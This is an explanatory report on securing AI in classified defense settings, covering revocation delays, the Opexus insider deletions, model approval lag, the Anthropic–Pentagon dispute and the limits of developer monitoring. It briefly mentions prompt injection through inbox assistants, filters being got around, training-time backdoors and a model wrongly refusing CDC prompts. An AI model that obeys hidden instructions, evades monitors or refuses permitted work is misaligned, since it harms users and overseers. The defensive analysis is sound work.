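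The usual compromise for a disconnected unit is to carry a recent list of revoked certificates and trust it until it expires. If a unit loses its connection on Monday with a list valid for seven days, and the authority revokes a soldier's certificate on Tuesday, the soldier can still log in for the rest of the week. The list expires the following Monday, and the unit either loses its AI assistant or starts to ignore the expiry date. If the server's clock is wrong, it can keep accepting an expired list without anyone noticing.

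A field unit does better with simple local measures. An administrator there can disable a soldier's account on the local server as soon as a message arrives by radio or courier, and the soldier's commander can take away his card. Similarly, an air-gapped site that receives files once a week can import revocation lists with its software updates, but it also needs a telephone number that a security officer can call on the other six days.

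### Adding up the delay

The time between the moment someone should lose access and the moment they actually do has four parts:

total delay = detection + decision + propagation + remaining session life

Detection ends when a responsible person learns that something has changed. Decision ends when someone with authority orders the cutoff. Propagation is the time the order takes to reach every server, door and device. Remaining session life is how long existing sessions and access tokens last after that. It comes last in the sum because a user can obtain a new token a second before the block arrives.

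The table gives a slow case and a fast one for the dismissed engineer. The times are invented.

| Part of the delay | Slow | Fast | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 16 hours, because the site hears the next morning | None, because the site knew in advance | Notice from the employer, vetting alerts, monitoring of logs |
| Decision | 3 hours | 10 minutes | A written rule that lets the duty officer act alone |
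| Propagation | 4 hours | 15 minutes | One directory for all accounts, online status checks, a prepared script |
| Session life | 1 hour | 5 minutes | Short-lived access tokens, forced logout |
| Total | 24 hours | 30 minutes | |

A limit on outbound bandwidth doesn't shorten any of these. It reduces how much a thief can take in each hour of delay. If the limit is 10 megabits per second, the most that can leave in 24 hours is

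10 megabits × 86,400 seconds = 864,000 megabits = 108 gigabytes

or about 11% of a one-terabyte model. Without the limit, on a connection of one gigabit per second, the whole file could be gone in a little over two hours. The fast case alone isn't enough either. In 30 minutes at one gigabit per second, a thief could take 225 gigabytes, but at 10 megabits she could take only about 2.

The 11% is an upper limit, since other traffic uses part of the connection. It rises to about 22% if the thief first converts the weights to half their size. Part of a weights file is usually of little use by itself, though it could help someone who hopes to get the rest later.

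By the same arithmetic, the longer deadlines for national security systems look generous. An engineer who resigns on a Friday and keeps her access for five working days has a full week, enough to copy out 756 gigabytes. Ten working days after a transfer is two weeks, enough for 1.5 terabytes, more than the whole model. These deadlines are reasonable for an analyst who can only ask the model questions, but a site should set shorter ones for anyone who can reach the weights.

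Bandwidth limits protect the government's documents much less than they protect the model. A page of plain text is about 3 kilobytes, so 108 gigabytes could hold 36 million pages. A day's delay in revoking access could expose every report in the system, even if most of the model stays safe.

Better technology mostly shortens the time a revocation takes to propagate and the time open sessions last, and these aren't always the longest parts of the delay. In Jack Teixeira's case, the delay came from his supervisors' failure to report him fully, so faster servers would not have stopped him any sooner.

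### The Opexus case

In February 2025 Opexus, a software company in Washington, fired twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter but cut off only one brother's access in time. Opexus provided software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. The brothers had gone to prison after pleading guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access a government computer without authorization, among other crimes, but they still passed Opexus's background checks. The company told CyberScoop that it decided to fire them when it learned of their convictions, which the press had widely reported at the time.

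The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives the times almost to the minute. Opexus fired the brothers on February 18 at about 4:50 p.m. By then, Sohaib's remote connection and Windows account no longer worked, and he failed to get in at 4:55. Muneeb got in at the same time and told his brother he was still connected. At 4:56 he opened an agency's database, blocked other users from changing it and deleted it. At 4:58 he deleted a Department of Homeland Security database.

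By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, an average of one every 35 seconds. Many held records of public requests for government documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and some held sensitive investigative files. At 4:59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs after deleting databases. The brothers used the tool when they didn't know a command, so they didn't need to be experts to do this damage.

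Prosecutors have not explained why Muneeb's access outlasted his brother's. Opexus admitted that the dismissals "were not handled in an appropriate manner," but did not say which step went wrong. Sohaib alleged in an email that the databases shared one username and password, according to The Washington Times (2025). If he was right, the shared password would still have worked after both brothers' personal accounts were disabled, from any machine that could still reach the databases. But Muneeb was still on the company's network five minutes after he lost his job, so the simplest explanation is that someone disabled Sohaib's access and either missed Muneeb's or got to it too late.

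Opexus had no trouble with detection or decision, since it chose when to fire the two employees, but propagation failed for one of them. The limits for national security systems presumably didn't apply to these civilian databases, and they might not have helped much. A company could cut off an employee at 11 p.m., satisfy the same-day rule and still lose all 96 databases. If the deletions had run at an even pace, about 41 would have been gone after 30 minutes. The reliable remedy is to disable access before telling the employee, which American employers often do, as Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026) describes. This is unkind, but telling administrators first leaves them aggrieved and still able to log in.

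Leaving the brothers with their devices was a separate failure. At 6:22 p.m. Muneeb plugged a USB drive into his company laptop and copied about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The files were on the laptop, so blocking his network access at that point would not have stopped him. Two days later he tried at least three times to get into a Department of Homeland Security laptop. On February 21 an accomplice wiped both brothers' company laptops by reinstalling their operating systems. On February 24 Muneeb drove to Texas with a government identity card, a type with a chip that can open doors and log in to computers. Prosecutors did not allege that the card still worked, but nobody had collected it in six days.

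Some of the losses were permanent. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reported that some agencies lost every information request they received between February 14 and 18, and that another lost its records for the month after the firing. The first group's gap was short, which suggests that older backups survived.

Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud on April 15, 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. The department announced that a jury had convicted Sohaib, who faced up to 21 years in prison and was due to be sentenced on September 9. In July, the department's page on the case listed a sentencing hearing for December 16, 2026, but did not specify which brother it was for, so at least one of them apparently has yet to be sentenced.

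### Copies, memories and destroyed keys

Muneeb had also transferred about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network to computers he controlled. According to the indictment, he was still using them to get into strangers' email, airline and bank accounts in December 2025, nearly ten months after he was fired. Closing his account at 4:50 p.m. would have saved the databases, but he would still have had everything he had copied earlier.

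Revocation doesn't erase what a person knows. An engineer who maintained a classified model may remember how its filters work and which prompts got past them. A site can change a password in minutes, but the developer would have to change the filters or retrain the model to make that knowledge useless. At every level of confidentiality, CNSS adds controls that remind people who leave of their continuing legal obligations. These controls deter some people and help with prosecution.

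Encryption helps with some copies that are out of reach. If a thief has only an encrypted copy of the weights, destroying the key makes that copy unreadable, provided the encryption is sound. Security staff call this cryptographic erasure. Deleting a key also takes only a moment, while wiping a disk by overwriting a terabyte at 200 megabytes per second takes about 83 minutes.

Destroying the key to encrypted weights revokes access only if no other copy of the key survives. A copy may remain in a backup, in a file where an engineer once saved it, or with the thief. If five custodians hold shares of the key and any two can rebuild it, at least four shares must be destroyed. A server that has already decrypted the weights into memory will keep answering questions until someone shuts it down. If an insider copied the weights from that memory, she has them in readable form and doesn't need the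 key.

At the end of a contract, a developer might ask a site to destroy the encryption key to the developer's weights in front of a witness, then delete the files. Sites normally also destroy any drives that have held classified data. Destroying a key can't be undone, so if a custodian destroys the only key to an adapter that an agency trained on its own reports, the agency has to train the adapter again.

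### Emergency accounts and mistaken lockouts

The faster and more automatic a cutoff is, the less chance anyone has to catch a mistake. A personnel system may mark the wrong Sergeant Garcia as dismissed, and she loses her AI assistant during a night shift as an analyst, while a convoy waits for her answer. The rule on idle accounts can also lock out someone who returns from a four-month course. If an automatic system wrongly blocks one user in a thousand each month, a site with 400 users will have about five such cases a year.

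CNSS lists the 30-minute rule as protecting confidentiality and integrity, but not availability. The rule sets no deadline for restoring access to someone the site blocked by mistake, so a site that wants one has to write its own.

One remedy is an emergency account, which a site activates in a crisis without the usual approvals. CNSS requires systems to disable emergency and temporary accounts automatically within 72 hours, but exempts accounts "of last resort". A careful site keeps the emergency account's credentials sealed and requires two people to open them. On an AI system, the account should let its user query the model but not access the weights or the logs.

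A user who has been locked out should not use the emergency account. At night, nobody may know whether the block was a mistake, and if it was correct, giving the user that account would undo it. A cleared colleague with the same need to know can ask the model the user's questions until the security officer has checked the facts.

Sites can also base how much access they revoke on the strength of the evidence. If an alert is vague, the site can first remove the most dangerous powers, such as exporting files, changing logs and reaching the weights, and let the person keep reading and asking questions during the investigation. If there is good evidence against an administrator, partial removal is too risky because the powers she needs for her job are the dangerous ones. The site has to remove them all, even though a repair may have to wait.

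The next day, someone who didn't use the emergency account should review what its user did and whether the original block was right. CNSS also requires a review of all accounts at least every quarter, when reviewers can find emergency accounts that nobody closed. A site can test the whole revocation process at the same time with a drill on a volunteer's accounts. The security officer times the drill from when the personnel office sends its notice until the last server denies the volunteer access.

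## What the security rules cost operations, and what relaxing them risks

A mistaken lockout sets one analyst back a night's work. Slow approvals affect nearly everyone who uses AI on a defense network, because the models there are usually older than the ones the public can buy and often do less.

### How far defense models lag

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release. The Pentagon doesn't regularly publish its results against that target, but a few dates are public.

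| Model | Public release | Reached a government user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024, in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, for testing | About 14 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | November 2024, in Palantir's level 6 service | Under 5 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | By August 2025, on the Venado supercomputer | At most 4½ months |
| Claude Mythos | April 7, 2026, to selected customers | Mid-April 2026, at the NSA | About 10 days |

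The cases aren't strictly comparable, because Microsoft's copy of GPT-4 still needed accreditation, while Los Alamos was already using o3 for research. Companies also announce their successes and say little about models still waiting, so the typical gap may be longer. The NSA date comes from news reports cited in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (United States District Court, Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. It isn't clear whether the agency ran Mythos on a classified network. If it did, procedure and priorities explain more of the usual delay than technology does.

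The lag also depends on how often developers release new models. If a new version comes out every R months and approval takes A months, users are on average A ÷ R versions behind. With a release every three months and approval taking four and a half months, that is 1.5 versions. If the developer starts releasing every six weeks, users will be three versions behind, even though approval takes no longer than before.

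Some of the delay has causes other than security. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, almost seven months after its addition was announced in February 2026, and negotiations over contracts and features may account for some of that time.

### Missing features

One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official had no API, no way to build agents and no assistant in the email inbox. The twelvefold difference is one anonymous person's estimate and probably describes the tasks that AI does best.

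Access to features may also vary within the department. In July 2026 a GenAI.mil team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents, so some users evidently had a tool that this official lacked. Vincent reported that the Pentagon described ChatGPT Mil at launch as centered on chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot, with other features "sequenced over time."

Some of the missing features are risky. An assistant that reads an inbox will also read messages from strangers, any of whom can hide instructions in the text. An API lets a program send thousands of requests without a person looking at any of them. An office that wants these features needs to set up the permission checks and volume limits that agents require, which takes time. But a user who gets no explanation can't tell whether a feature was withheld as a deliberate precaution or just hasn't been approved yet.

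### The price of an authorization

Anthropic's experience shows roughly how long approval can take. DCSA granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the federal court for the Northern District of California. Claude was authorized for impact levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, more than two years after its public release, though Anthropic may not have spent all that time seeking approval.

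The cost is harder to establish. GAO reported in 2024 that agencies and cloud providers gave cost estimates for a FedRAMP authorization ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because they counted different things. The Pentagon's additional controls, the sponsor's time and any cleared building cost extra. A startup with only one interested government office can't spread this expense over many customers the way a large cloud company can.

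Staffing is a recurring problem. There is no reliable public count of cleared AI engineers, but a single resignation can leave a developer short. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one engineer on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or five once they take vacations. If one of the five resigns, the other four cover only 160 hours, leaving eight hours uncovered every week. A new hire may wait eight months for a Top Secret clearance, and the company can't clear spare engineers in advance. The quickest solution is to hire someone who already holds a clearance, often from another contractor, which is then short an engineer.

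### Anthropic's removal from Pentagon systems

In 2026, the Pentagon lost the main AI model it used on classified systems because of a contract dispute. It wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

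Pentagon officials argued that no company should have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also wrote that Anthropic could alter the model or its guardrails and might make its software stop working. On March 3, 2026, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

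On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent). The 180 days had run out more than a week earlier. He didn't explain what the 90% measured, so the remaining 10% could have been a few minor programs or the hardest ones to move.

Hegseth had relied on two laws for his designation of Anthropic, and Anthropic has won under the first but lost under the second. The first concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27 the Northern District of California ruled the designation under that law unlawful, finding that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had no articulable basis for expecting sabotage.

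The second law, from 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that no bad motive was necessary because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on the small news site Bot Mutiny. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was never meant to punish a contractor for openly enforcing its own terms.

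Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to reconsider (Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in Clearinghouse's lawsuit database. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

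### The NSA's loss of Mythos 5

Parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The agency had been using the model to find weaknesses in software, according to Iran Herald's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, which republished a summary by the Russian state outlet RT of a New York Times report. RT has an obvious interest in embarrassing the United States, but its summary is consistent with DiMolfetta's account.

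The NSA's users lost access to the model after the June export restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models. The government imposed the restrictions for national security, which was also why the NSA was using the model. Anthropic restored the models on July 1, but that doesn't establish when the NSA's users regained access.

The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so one part of the department was relying on a new Anthropic model while the rest was removing the company's older ones. The federal court for the Northern District of California cited the government's interest in Mythos as a reason to doubt that officials really feared sabotage. The NSA may instead have considered the model useful enough to be worth the risk.

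### Dependence on one supplier

In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. In September, Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model." Both can be right, because another vendor's model can help in an emergency only if it is already on the classified network, with an authorization and trained users. Moving the work took more than six months, even with senior officials pushing for it.

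In both cases, government decisions, not a technical failure or a hostile act by the supplier, interrupted access. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. A plan for losing a supplier therefore has to cover court rulings, export orders and contract disputes as well as cyberattacks and bankruptcy.

Keeping a copy of the weights on site reduces a department's dependence on the developer only for a while. Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch," and the model it had delivered would have kept running. The appeals court replied that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that are "trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny). A department that wants current models needs the developer's cooperation for each new version, so the developer keeps some influence even without access to the old one.

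Michael's remedy is to use several models. If each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both that year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But the causes may well be related, since two models can run on the same cloud and one export order can cover both developers. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking designation. Technology trade groups filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities (Clearinghouse). If suppliers become wary of defense work, the Pentagon will find it harder to keep several.

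A second model also costs money and adds some risk. It needs its own tests, filters and cleared staff, and it creates another set of weights to guard. Prompts written for one model may work badly on another. An office with critical work should still keep a second model installed and run a sample of real tasks through it every month, because a backup that nobody has tried may fail when it's needed.

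### What the developer can't see

The developer of a commercial chatbot can use software to flag suspicious requests as they arrive, and its staff can examine a conversation, suspend an account or change a filter. On a classified system, the isolation that protects prompts from outsiders also prevents the developer from doing most of this.

Claude Gov, the version Anthropic made for national security users, shows how little control a developer may keep over its model. A monitor scored prompts for risk but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor the scores. After delivery, Anthropic could not alter the model or shut it down. Its usage policy was a contractual promise that it had no technical means to enforce. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated these facts as undisputed. They mean that Anthropic could not have disabled the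 model in the middle of an operation, as the Pentagon feared. They also mean that Anthropic would probably not have found out if an office had used Claude for something the contract prohibited.

Malfunctions are also harder to fix on classified systems. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the government to fix it. On a Secret network, the person who notices a fault may not be allowed to show the developer the prompt that caused it. A description vague enough to release, such as "it sometimes confuses two units of measurement," may not give an engineer enough detail to reproduce the fault. Some wrong answers look right, so nobody reports them. A developer with millions of commercial conversations can spot a pattern in such errors, but one classified office may see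 only a handful.

The developer can still ask its customers questions, but that has become risky. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, reportedly the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon the company didn't object to that use. Michael's worry is understandable, since a commander can't depend on a supplier that might object halfway through a mission, but the episode gives other developers a reason not to ask such questions.

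The government can supervise its own users because it has lawyers, inspectors general and the authority to read every prompt, and it can see what happened after the model answered. But an agency may be slow to investigate a program its leaders favor, and its staff know less than the developer about how the model fails. The monitor's risk scores are useful only if a cleared person reads them.

### Cleared developer staff and their critics

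In its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI tries to solve this problem by using its own cleared engineers and safety researchers and by running the filters itself. This improves on a score that the developer never sees, because a cleared researcher can look at the prompt behind a fault, and a filter inside the network can block a forbidden request without sending it outside.

Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, but his objection has some force. A filter processes only the text of a request. If a user asks a model to match names against a list of addresses, the text may not reveal whether the people are Americans or whether a court has approved the search. If a user asks for a ranking of targets, the filter can't determine whether an officer will review the list before anyone fires. Developers'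 staff can learn these facts only if the government gives them a need to know.

A different criticism is that developers are getting too close to the work they are supposed to check. Biddle found that all four of the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with AI companies include an "information sharing" clause that sets up a two-way exchange. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies AI and military conflict, told him the engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance and killing. An engineer whose job is to make the model useful to a targeting team isn't well placed to object to how the team uses it.

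In the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, Michael listed the ability to alter guardrails among his reasons for calling the company a risk. OpenAI keeps that ability when it runs its own filters. Under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law, good intentions would not protect a developer whose filter blocked something the Pentagon considered essential. But the majority stressed that Anthropic had refused a contract term, so a developer whose contract explicitly allows its filters may be safer. Still, a developer that expects to lose its business whenever its safeguards interfere with the Pentagon's work has an incentive to make them weak.

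The security rules also prevent a cleared researcher who sees apparent misuse from describing it to her own chief executive if he lacks the clearance or the need to know. She can go to an inspector general, who works for the government. The agreement therefore needs to specify who she can report concerns to, whether she can pause the use in question while someone reviews it, and what summary may leave the network.

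In the meantime, the developer could supply a thousand unclassified test questions with each model to help detect malfunctions. The site could run them every week and release only the number of correct answers, which a reviewer can check in seconds. A sudden drop would alert the developer to a faulty installation or a bad conversion of the weights, but the test would not detect misuse.

### Attempts to go faster

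Several programs aim to shorten the wait for software and staff. The public evidence for them still consists largely of launch dates and goals.

| Program | What it removes | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, announced September 2025 | Static checklists and occasional manual reviews | Few public figures on time saved |
| Software Fast Track (SWFT), launched 2025 | Much of the manual review of a vendor's paperwork | Few public figures on time saved |
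| FedRAMP 20x, launched 2025 | The agency sponsor, in its first pilot, and much of the written description of controls | First approvals within months, at the Low level |
| Reciprocity between agencies | Repeat tests of a product another office has tested | Uneven, because the second official still answers for the risk |
| Quicker clearances | Waiting for a final decision, or for a second agency to repeat one | Fast transfers within the department, but long waits for new applicants |

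The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct is the Pentagon's planned successor to its general process for authorizing systems. Automated tools would check a system's condition continuously, so officials could see current weaknesses instead of relying on a year-old report. This suits AI services, which change often. However, the tools can detect only the problems they are programmed to check for, such as a missing patch, and can't measure whether a new model is easier to trick than the old one.

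Under SWFT, the Pentagon asks vendors for a software bill of materials, a list of every component in a product, and for an assessment by an outside firm. It then reviews this evidence with automated tools. When researchers discover a flaw in a common component, officials can use the lists to find every affected product within minutes. The list is less informative for a language model. It can identify the program that loads the weights but not what the model learned in training, so a backdoor learned in training would not appear on it.

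FedRAMP 20x replaces long written descriptions with evidence that a computer can check, such as a live report showing that every administrator account uses multifactor authentication. Its first pilot covered services for low-risk information. A company that wants impact level 4 or above still needs the Pentagon's extra controls, a defense sponsor and DISA's decision, so the program doesn't remove the slowest steps for classified work.

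In 2024 the deputy defense secretary told the whole department to practice reciprocity, which means accepting another office's tests instead of repeating them. But an authorizing official who does this gets little credit if all goes well and much of the blame if it doesn't, so repeating the tests is safer for the official's career. Reuse also carries a security risk, because one assessor's mistake can spread to every office that relies on the result. A sensible official reuses the evidence but checks whether the new users, data and connections create a new risk.

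AI staff appear to have no widely available clearance process of their own, so they depend on general measures, such as interim eligibility and quick transfers for people who already hold a clearance. This limits what the other programs can achieve. Suppose a new site needs an authorization, which takes 120 days, and a Top Secret clearance for its engineer, which takes 243 days. Even if the Pentagon cuts the authorization to 30 days, the site still opens on day 243. It would open sooner only if the developer already had a cleared engineer.

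### Delay as a security risk

Pentagon officials argue that slow approval can make the country less safe, and the NSA's experience supports them. While the agency lacks its best tool for finding software flaws, the flaws remain for somebody else to find. Delay can also leave a model running behind an old filter that outsiders have learned to get around. People without a good tool at work may turn to a private one outside government controls. The official who used Claude at home didn't describe taking government information there, but a colleague facing a deadline might take some home.

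Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made a similar argument about classification in an October 2026 memo. He wrote that outdated procedures lead to wrong classifications and slow innovation by "trapping vital data in stovepipes" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). He ordered a small trial, within six months, of AI tools to help classify information. The department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

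Josh Wallin, a defense analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that the concern about over-classification was justified. Allies may not receive a warning they need if it is stuck in review. He also thought most of the information was probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much.

The argument is weaker when a newer model makes little difference to the result. An office that summarizes travel rules loses almost nothing by waiting four months for one, but an office that defends networks against attackers who have the latest models may lose a great deal.

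### Losses that can't be undone

The case for caution is that some losses are permanent. The Pentagon can delay approving a model until next month, but it can't recall copied weights or hide a source's name again once an enemy knows it. Wallin warned that automated classification could make mistakes faster, and that a secret could reach an adversary through an ally with poor security. A reviewer who releases one page at a time may also miss what an adversary could learn by combining the pages.

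Both arguments can go into one inequality. If hurrying saves d days, each worth b, and adds a probability p of a loss that costs L, then hurrying pays when

d × b > p × L

Suppose hurrying saves 100 days worth $1 million each, and the possible loss, L, is $10 billion. Hurrying is then worthwhile only if p, the added probability of that loss, is below 1%. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows p to within a factor of ten. That uncertainty favors caution where L is enormous, as with the names of spies, and speed where L is small.

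Permanent losses also differ in how long they matter. Stolen weights lose much of their value as better models appear, while the design of a nuclear weapon can stay dangerous for decades. A site could therefore reasonably accept more risk to an unmodified older model than to the documents it processes.

### Talent and open research

Extending clearance requirements can also weaken the developers the Pentagon relies on. A researcher with other offers may not want to wait eight months for a clearance, list every foreign friend for an investigator and submit future writing for government review. A company that required clearances across its research staff would lose its noncitizen researchers. It could end up with a better-vetted staff that builds a worse model, which may also be less safe.

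Secrecy also slows the discovery of faults. If a cleared team finds that a model gives overconfident answers about satellite images, it may not be allowed to publish the finding, so other laboratories can repeat the error. Outside researchers can't check the team's work either.

The objection is weaker against the current rules, which mostly cover people who can reach the running service. Requiring clearances for a few dozen engineers doesn't stop a thousand of their colleagues from publishing. The objection would matter much more if Congress or the Pentagon extended vetting to everyone who trains a model. Those who favor that step can reply that a single dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor that nobody finds. Vetting fewer people, but requiring independent tests and a second person's approval for changes to the training process, would address part of that danger while driving away fewer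 skilled people.

### Controls that cost speed and controls that save it

Some controls are slow because their value comes from a person's judgment, but others are slow only because people do by hand what a computer could do better.

| Control | Effect on speed | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of material leaving a network | Slows every transfer | Can catch a secret in new wording |
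| Background investigations | Add months | Deter some spies and find some warning signs |
| Two-person approval for copying weights | Slows a rare action | Stops one dishonest administrator |
| Automated roster checks | Speed up new accounts and transfers | Remove outdated access sooner |
| A standard set of tests for new models | Saves time from the second model onward | Lets officials compare one model with another |
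| Reuse of earlier assessments | Avoids repeated work | Frees assessors for new risks, but can spread an old mistake |

Automated roster checks are the clearest example of a control that improves both security and operations. When an analyst requests an account, software can check everything in seconds except her need to know, which her supervisor confirms. If the supervisor normally answers within an hour but the paperwork takes a week, automation saves nearly the whole week. It can also end her old access on the day she transfers.

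An incorrect record can lock out an authorized user, so a site needs someone on duty who can correct it. The site should also keep measuring how long users wait for access, because a control that saved time with 50 users may create a queue with 5,000.
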